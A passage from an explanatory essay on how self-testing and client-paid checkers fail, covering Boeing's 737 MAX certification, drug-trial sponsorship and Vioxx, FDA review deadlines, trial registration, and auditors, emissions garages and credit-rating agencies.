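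The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flights and a fleet makes two million flights a year. MCAS would then wrongly push the nose down on about 20 flights a year. If the software switched itself off whenever the sensors disagreed, it would make this error only when both failed in the same way on the same flight. If the failures were independent, that would happen about once in 5,000 years. These numbers are invented, and real failures are not fully independent, but the example shows how much a second sensor can reduce the risk.

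With a single sensor, safety depended on the pilots. If one crew in ten failed to recover, the imaginary fleet would have two crashes a year. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react to this kind of failure within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about this test, and no rule required it to.

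The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut power to the motor. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

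After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots of the correct procedure without mentioning MCAS. In one analysis, the agency estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was finished. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months. Aviation's safety institutions are good at learning from accidents and near misses, but with the MAX they learned too slowly to prevent the second crash.

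### Employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it relies on delegated certification, in which Boeing employees called authorized representatives approve designs on its behalf. Until 2009, the FAA appointed the engineers who did this work at Boeing, and they answered to FAA specialists. After that, Boeing chose and managed them. By the time of the crashes, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 representatives.

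A representative had a clear formal duty to put the FAA's requirements first, but she worked for a company with a delivery schedule, and its managers influenced her pay and career. Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures measure perceptions, and without similar figures from other manufacturers, we cannot tell whether Boeing was unusual.

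The House Committee found that an authorised representative at Boeing raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and false sensor data, both central to the two crashes. His colleagues dismissed or did not thoroughly investigate some of his concerns, and he did not take them to the FAA. In 2013, another authorised representative had agreed with the plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function.

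Giving all the work back to the FAA might not have solved the problem. Its specialists described cases in which their managers had overruled them and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason people did not report them. In the same survey, 43% thought the agency delegated too much.

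Delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees throughout the decades in which flying became much safer, and Boeing's engineers knew the plane better than any outsider could. The weakness seems to have been that Boeing managed the representatives and stood to gain from their approval, while few people at the FAA could check their work. A December 2020 law kept delegation but required the FAA to approve new representatives and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

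### Engineering error or commercial pressure?

A rival explanation is that engineers made ordinary mistakes and relied on a false assumption about pilots. Boeing expected crews to treat an MCAS failure like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency that 737 pilots already had a procedure for. The assumption had some basis, because the procedure worked on the flight before the Lion Air crash. But the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without simulating all the alarms a failed sensor would set off.

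Poor communication also did harm. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, and appears to have learned only later that engineers had extended MCAS to low speeds. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing had admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

Some people blamed the airlines, although the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that its mechanic had offered as proof of a proper sensor repair. But Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that designers should not build in traps and expect crews to overcome them.

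Boeing described MCAS as an old function, left it out of the manual and assumed that pilots would react quickly. All three reduced the need for training or scrutiny, which is hard to explain as error, because innocent mistakes should sometimes have made the plane more expensive or delayed it. But investigators look for the mistakes that led to a crash and have little reason to list those that made a plane needlessly safe, which weakens this argument. Still, Boeing knew how to build a safer version, because the MCAS on its military tanker used two sensors.

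The most plausible account is that engineers misjudged how pilots would behave, and that commercial pressure made it less likely that anyone would test that judgment or tell the FAA about evidence against it. More realistic simulator tests might have revealed the problem even if Boeing's incentives had stayed the same. But Boeing went ahead with the design even after one of its test pilots had found part of the problem.

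### A door plug without its bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an exit that the airline did not need, and the four bolts meant to secure it were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so a supplier could repair some rivets. They did not record the removal, so it did not trigger an inspection, and nobody put the bolts back.

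The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. Only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had ever opened a door plug, and that person was on holiday. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated breaches of its parts-removal process. That history fits the normalization of deviance. In 2018 a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory urged the company to pause production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but it kept the line running.

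An expert panel that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes published its findings in February 2024. It had done most of its work before the door plug came off. The panel described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety, and found that frequent changes to procedures and training had confused employees. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorized representatives to protect them from interference. The panel judged this an improvement, but said managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

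Boeing's financial penalties were large, but most of the money wasn't fines. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a fine. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected Boeing's proposed guilty plea. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the government's request, after Boeing had accepted a new $1.1 billion agreement.

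The FAA also limited Boeing's production, much as the Federal Reserve had limited Wells Fargo's growth. After the door-plug accident, it barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX planes a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The limit's effect is hard to isolate because a strike and Boeing's own efforts to fix its factories kept output below 38 for much of that time.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, less than a tenth of the price of one MAX, for safety violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized representative to approve a MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the representative believed the plane did not meet the standards. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new planes, a power the agency had taken away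 after the crashes. Boeing and FAA inspectors would issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

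## What happens when drug makers test their own products?

US drug companies design, pay for and largely run the trials of their own new medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and decides whether the companies may sell them. Drug companies can't make any of that decision on the regulator's behalf, unlike Boeing's employees, who could approve parts of a new airliner.

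A company must send the FDA its plans before it gives an experimental drug to patients. When it applies for approval, it has to submit information on all the trials it sponsored, including those that failed. FDA doctors and statisticians then do their own analysis. The company bears the burden of proof, so a drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

A company that assesses its own product without needing approval can choose the tests, keep bad results to itself and launch when it likes. AI companies' own evaluations are closer to this than to drug trials. Even Boeing, which did need approval, broke no rule by keeping its test pilot's slow reaction from the FAA, whereas a drug company would have to report an equally bad trial.

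Doctors learn about drugs largely from journals and sales staff, and for a long time drug companies could choose which of their trials to publish.

### The trials that doctors didn't see

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, used the agency's files to find out what was missing from the journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), he and his colleagues traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

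| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published with the same result | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published (48 of 51) seemed positive.

Selective publication also gave doctors reason to think the drugs worked better than they did. Researchers measure a drug's advantage over placebo as an effect size, in units of the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%, and the increase for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs beat placebo by about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 points in the journals.

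Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether companies had not submitted the missing trials or editors had rejected them. Editors are less likely to be responsible for the 11 negative trials that were reported as positive, since those who wrote up the trials decided which results to emphasise.

The FDA's public records had gaps too. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* draws on files about six antidepressants that the researchers requested from the agency. The files lacked the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found four of the missing results on a drug company's website.

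### Why sponsors' trials favour sponsors

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined sponsorship more widely for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable results, for example, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often.

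*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that an earlier version of the review found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms. The 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to confirm this.

The review could not show that sponsorship caused these differences, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. For example, a company that drops its weak drugs early will have a high success rate in its later trials, even if those trials are unbiased. Sponsored trials were no worse than others on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment.

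In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials comparing different companies' newer antipsychotics and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. Good judgment about which drugs to test cannot explain this pattern, because one company's trials might show drug A beating drug B while another's showed B beating A. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose or by choosing an outcome on which its own drug does well. A quality checklist can miss this, because a carefully run trial may still compare the drugs in a way that favours the sponsor's.

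Sponsors also control much of the work after the design stage. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one of them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. Both percentages are probably higher than for ordinary trials, because successful trials tend to be cited more.

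### Vioxx and the missing placebo group

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. It hoped to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older drugs, so it ran a trial called VIGOR in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took Vioxx and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. As *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains, Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and gut problems, but the people who took it had more heart attacks. The rates were 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

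Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them, but to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. In 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled studies of naproxen and estimated that it prevented about 14%. Chance could explain part of the remaining gap, since the trial had only 24 heart attacks.

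Some people at Merck had suspected that the company's own drug was causing the cardiovascular events. In a March 2000 e-mail that later emerged in court, Merck's head of research wrote that the events were "clearly there". Merck said he changed his mind after seeing more evidence about naproxen.

Merck announced the results that month, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published them in November. The article reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx instead of 20. When the journal's editors learned of the other three in 2005, they published an "expression of concern". The authors replied that those three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. But the cut-off for heart problems was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, so the article covered a longer period for the drug's benefit than for its harm.

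The published report of ADVANTAGE, another Merck trial of Vioxx, left out some participants' deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes the report's lead author as saying that "the initial paper was written at Merck" and that he used the heart data the company gave him.

Merck continued to promote Vioxx as safe. On September 17, 2001, the FDA sent the company a warning letter objecting that it was playing down the heart attacks, according to *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Richard Reynolds, et al* (2023), a commentary on the investors' lawsuit that followed. The FDA accepted that naproxen might explain the results but said Merck had not shown that it did. Vioxx's label carried a warning about heart risks from April 2002. A later trial comparing Vioxx with placebo in people who had had bowel polyps found more heart attacks and strokes in the Vioxx group after 18 months of use. Merck withdrew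 the drug within days, on September 30, 2004.

More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then, and nobody knows how many it harmed. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate that it may have caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests there may have been 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the polyp trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to every user, and many people took the drug only briefly.

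### Who could have acted earlier?

Merck was in the best position to act. It could have begun a placebo-controlled trial designed to count heart attacks in 2000, when the VIGOR results raised the question of whether Vioxx caused them. Jüni and colleagues pooled the Vioxx trials in the order they came out, and found that the results available by the end of 2000 suggested the drug more than doubled the risk of a heart attack. Merck disputed their method, and much of the evidence came from VIGOR. Even so, the case for a further trial was strong. Merck also had a strong commercial reason not to run one, as Vioxx was a major source of revenue and brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003.

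The FDA received the VIGOR data in June 2000 but took 22 months to get the new warning onto the label. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the FDA to ask for more safety testing, but it did not. The FDA's power was greatest before it approved a drug, when it knew least about the drug. Until 2007, it could not order a company to run a new trial of a drug already on sale or to change the label, so it had to negotiate or threaten to take the drug off the market.

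The journal could have asked harder questions about the naproxen explanation. It also sold more than 900,000 reprints of the VIGOR article, most of them to Merck. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) examines the conflicts at both the agency and the journal.

Merck has always denied wrongdoing over the safety of Vioxx. Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, wrote on the company's behalf that any suggestion of impropriety was "simply false". The courts never fully settled the matter. In *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010), the US Supreme Court decided only that investors who accused Merck of fraud had sued in time, and Merck settled with them in 2016 for $830 million. In 2007 it had agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims, without admitting fault. The patient settlement equaled about two years of Vioxx sales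 at the 2003 level, so the prospect of lawsuits may not have deterred Merck much.

### Reviewing drugs against a deadline

Regulators also face pressure. In the 1980s and early 1990s, patients and companies complained that the FDA took too long to approve useful drugs, and delays can also lead to deaths. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return it promised faster decisions. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of its spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. This gives the FDA some of the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. The agency aimed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for the most important drugs.

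Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in 2008 whether these deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the others.

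The FDA responded that the deadlines were only guidelines and that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter corrected the mistakes and added more recent data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the new rates as 15% for 88 drugs approved just before the deadline and 5% for 226 others.

These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%, and the difference could easily be chance. The comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which is evidence against the objection that difficult drugs simply take longer to review and cause more trouble later. Difficulty alone should have made the late approvals at least as risky.

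Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) extended the analysis in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggest that reviewers who are short of time cut back on the last stage, when the agency settles the label and decides how to manage known risks. Missing a deadline hurts the agency quickly and visibly, while a poor decision may damage its reputation only years later, if ever. The pump engineer's employer creates the same imbalance when it wants both output and care but measures only output.

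Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the new study also contained clear errors and ignored obvious alternative explanations. The evidence that deadlines cause harm is therefore suggestive but contested.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a faster review programme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one to two months, instead of ten to twelve, on a drug that served a national priority such as affordability. The legal standard for approval stayed the same. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the agency awarded vouchers for 22 drugs and had approved 12 of them by November 2026, several at least eight months early. They included the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss.

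Critics objected to the programme's speed and to how the FDA chose the drugs. Some suspected the agency of favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as cutting prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

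On November 12, 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved its speedy review programme. The agency had awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May, and its career scientists were again overseeing the timetable for the nine drugs still under review. The health department disputes this and says the pilot is ongoing. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency also appears to have stopped publishing its letters declining to approve drugs. Those letters let outsiders compare a company's account of a setback with the regulator's reasons.

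It is too early to tell whether the fast reviews were less safe, since Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before Merck withdrew it. Twelve approvals are also too few for a good test. If haste raised the rate of serious safety problems from 5% to 15%, only about one more of the twelve drugs would have such a problem.

### Naming the outcome in advance

Trial registration is the best-supported remedy for selective publication. Researchers record the trial and its main outcome in a public database before the trial starts. This makes it harder to hide a failed trial or to replace a disappointing outcome with a more favorable one.

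Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. By the usual standard, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, so researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the data can report a success in more than a fifth of trials of useless drugs. Having to name the outcome beforehand cuts that to one trial in forty.

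Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large heart trials with funding from a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Industry co-funding did not explain the change, nor did whether the trials compared the treatment with a placebo or another drug. About half of the later trials did find a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which the researchers might have presented as the main result before the registry existed.

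Registration is unlikely to account for the whole drop. Researchers would need to test about 33 unrelated outcomes to get a 57% success rate from useless drugs, so many of the earlier treatments must have worked. Later trials also had less room to show improvement, because patients were already receiving the drugs that earlier trials had shown to work. Registration began at about the same time for all these trials, so the study cannot separate its effect from other changes in medicine. Very large trials often fail to show a benefit anyway. Only 33 of the 120 covered in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* showed a significant benefit on the main outcome.

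A second comparison, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), deals directly with drug companies. It repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Leading journals had required trial registration since 2005, and a 2007 law had made it compulsory for many trials. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with their true result, six did not appear, and two appeared only in a combined analysis that made them look positive. The share of non-positive trials reported accurately rose to 47%, from 11% of the older trials on a slightly different count. The inflation in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. For the two newest drugs, the researchers found no selective publication.

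This evidence covers only a few drugs, and their makers also had to worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement. But the improvement came among trials with disappointing results, where registration should help most.

Registration would probably have helped less with Vioxx. VIGOR's main outcome was stomach and gut problems, and Merck reported it as planned. The danger showed up in an outcome the trial was not designed to test, and the dispute was over what it meant. Turner and colleagues studied only how well drugs worked, so their results don't show whether companies had become more open about harms.

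Enforcement has been weak as well. Turner and colleagues noted that the US government had failed to collect the more than $5 billion in fines that had built up under the 2007 law, and that many journals still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. They would prefer journals to decide whether to publish a trial based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the result. By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered this option, but few of the major medical ones did.

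## Can a checker be independent of the company that pays it?

A drug company that has to register its trials still runs them itself. Many industries use outside checkers instead. Accounting firms audit companies' books, rating agencies judge their bonds, and garages test cars' exhaust. In most of these markets, though, the client chooses and pays the checker.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $50,000 from a factory over the coming years, but finds that it pollutes more than the law allows. If she hides this, there is a 5% chance that the regulator will find out and take away her licence, which is worth $500,000 to her, so lying costs her $25,000 on average. If she tells the truth, the factory may replace her with a more lenient auditor. If she has few rivals, the chance of that might be 30%, and honesty costs her $15,000 on average, which is less than lying. If she has many, the chance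 might be 80%, and honesty costs her $40,000 on average, which is more than lying.

Doubling the chance of discovery would raise the auditor's expected loss from lying to $50,000, which would make honesty more profitable again. Letting someone else choose the auditor would also make honesty more profitable, because the factory could no longer replace her.

Competition can also make audits less reliable without changing any auditor's behaviour. If only one auditor in five is lenient, but factories that fail keep switching auditors until they pass, the lenient auditors will end up with all the dirty factories.

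### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has had a market like this since 1996. Its High Court introduced environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator.

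As safeguards, the scheme barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost about $800 at a typical plant. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

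Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked about half at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

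- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

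Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. Most of their readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The colleges found that 59% of the plants were over the limit.

The results for all pollutants together were as follows.

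| | Within the limit, according to the colleges | Within the limit, according to the auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hired the auditor | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at those they audited under the old system. The improvement was therefore not simply a result of better auditors choosing to join the new system. The same evidence also counts against the idea that the auditors had been incompetent.

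The plants themselves then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution readings at plants in the new system were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of lower water pollution. The oxygen that the waste uses up, one measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants without further treatment, against a limit of 30. If it had fallen by the average for water pollutants, it would have dropped by about 60, to about 130. That is a substantial improvement, but it would still leave a typical plant far over the limit, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

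Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading over ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings under one and a half times the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated reduction, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

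### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not which parts were necessary. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business despite the re-checks.

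The pollution levels that auditors reported fell during the first year under the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus was not randomised, so another change at the same time might explain the jump, but reported levels did not jump at the other plants. The evidence that re-checks alone made auditors more careful is weaker.

The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors whose work they rechecked. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so they did not have to persuade the plants to pay for auditors they could not choose.

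### Passing dirty cars in New York

Most US states leave vehicle emissions tests to private garages, partly because this lowers costs for drivers and gives them more choice. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, but a garage that passes a car may win years of repair work from the car's owner.

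Pass rates were about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for the area and for the car's age, model and mileage. Since 93% of cars passed, this means that roughly one in 80 would-be failures passed instead.

Crowded areas differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that rivalry was responsible. Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Rivals also made little difference for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate, or for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Rivals made the most difference to new garages, which had to win customers from established ones.

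This pattern makes competition the most likely explanation, though Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain. They estimate that rivals within 0.2 miles led to at least 39,000 extra passes in four years. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages wrongly pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Even at 20%, New York's garages would have wrongly passed about 490,000 cars, so these nearby rivals would explain only about 8% of the total. Drivers can go further than 0.2 miles to find a lenient garage, so competition as a whole probably explains a larger share.

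When prices were fixed, English hospitals competed by giving heart-attack patients better care. New York garages that tested car emissions also had fixed prices, but they seem to have competed by passing cars that should have failed. Customers got what they wanted in both cases, but the pollution from those cars mostly affects people who aren't the garage's customers.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

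Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors want accurate ratings, but the borrower usually pays for the rating and would prefer a high one. Agencies charged investors instead until the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying was making it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch grew by different amounts. Where Fitch gained more, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and Standard & Poor's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, firms with speculative ratings were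 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with safer ratings, but 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, so it has less reason to do so when a new rival reduces those profits. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unmeasured differences between industries. Results for government bonds are mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes garages lenient.

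Separate evidence suggests that it matters who pays. A study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged borrowers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

This evidence does not settle how far ratings caused the financial crisis of 2008, which centred on mortgage securities. Becker and Milbourn warn that their results have limited bearing on the crisis, because Fitch already had a large presence in the market for those securities. In 2011 the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies "key enablers" of the crisis and reported that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. But in 2018 Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that mortgage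 securities with top ratings had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. An almost riskless investment should not lose that much, but the loss seems too small to have caused the crisis without heavy borrowing by banks and a panic among investors.

Borrowers still pay the big rating agencies. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate securities of this kind, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and it has not adopted the scheme.

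### Auditors after Enron

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a conviction for obstructing justice put the firm out of business in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

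Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had good reason to protect its reputation. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on it much more than the firm did. Concern for a firm's reputation may do little to restrain people whose careers depend on keeping one client happy.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also made a committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which licenses audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former SEC chairmen wanted the law to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

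PCAOB inspectors call an audit deficient if the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, even if the accounts were correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
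| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the share of inspected audits with faults is probably higher than the share for audits in general. The combined rate for the Big Four audit firms was 8% in 2025. It had been 12% in 2020 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Across all the firms inspected, the rate was 39% in 2024. For audits of brokerage firms, it was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

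More than twenty years after the reforms, inspectors were still finding that auditors had often approved accounts on too little evidence. The recent improvement may be real. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and that a PCAOB staff report in October 2026 described better audits across a broad range of firms.

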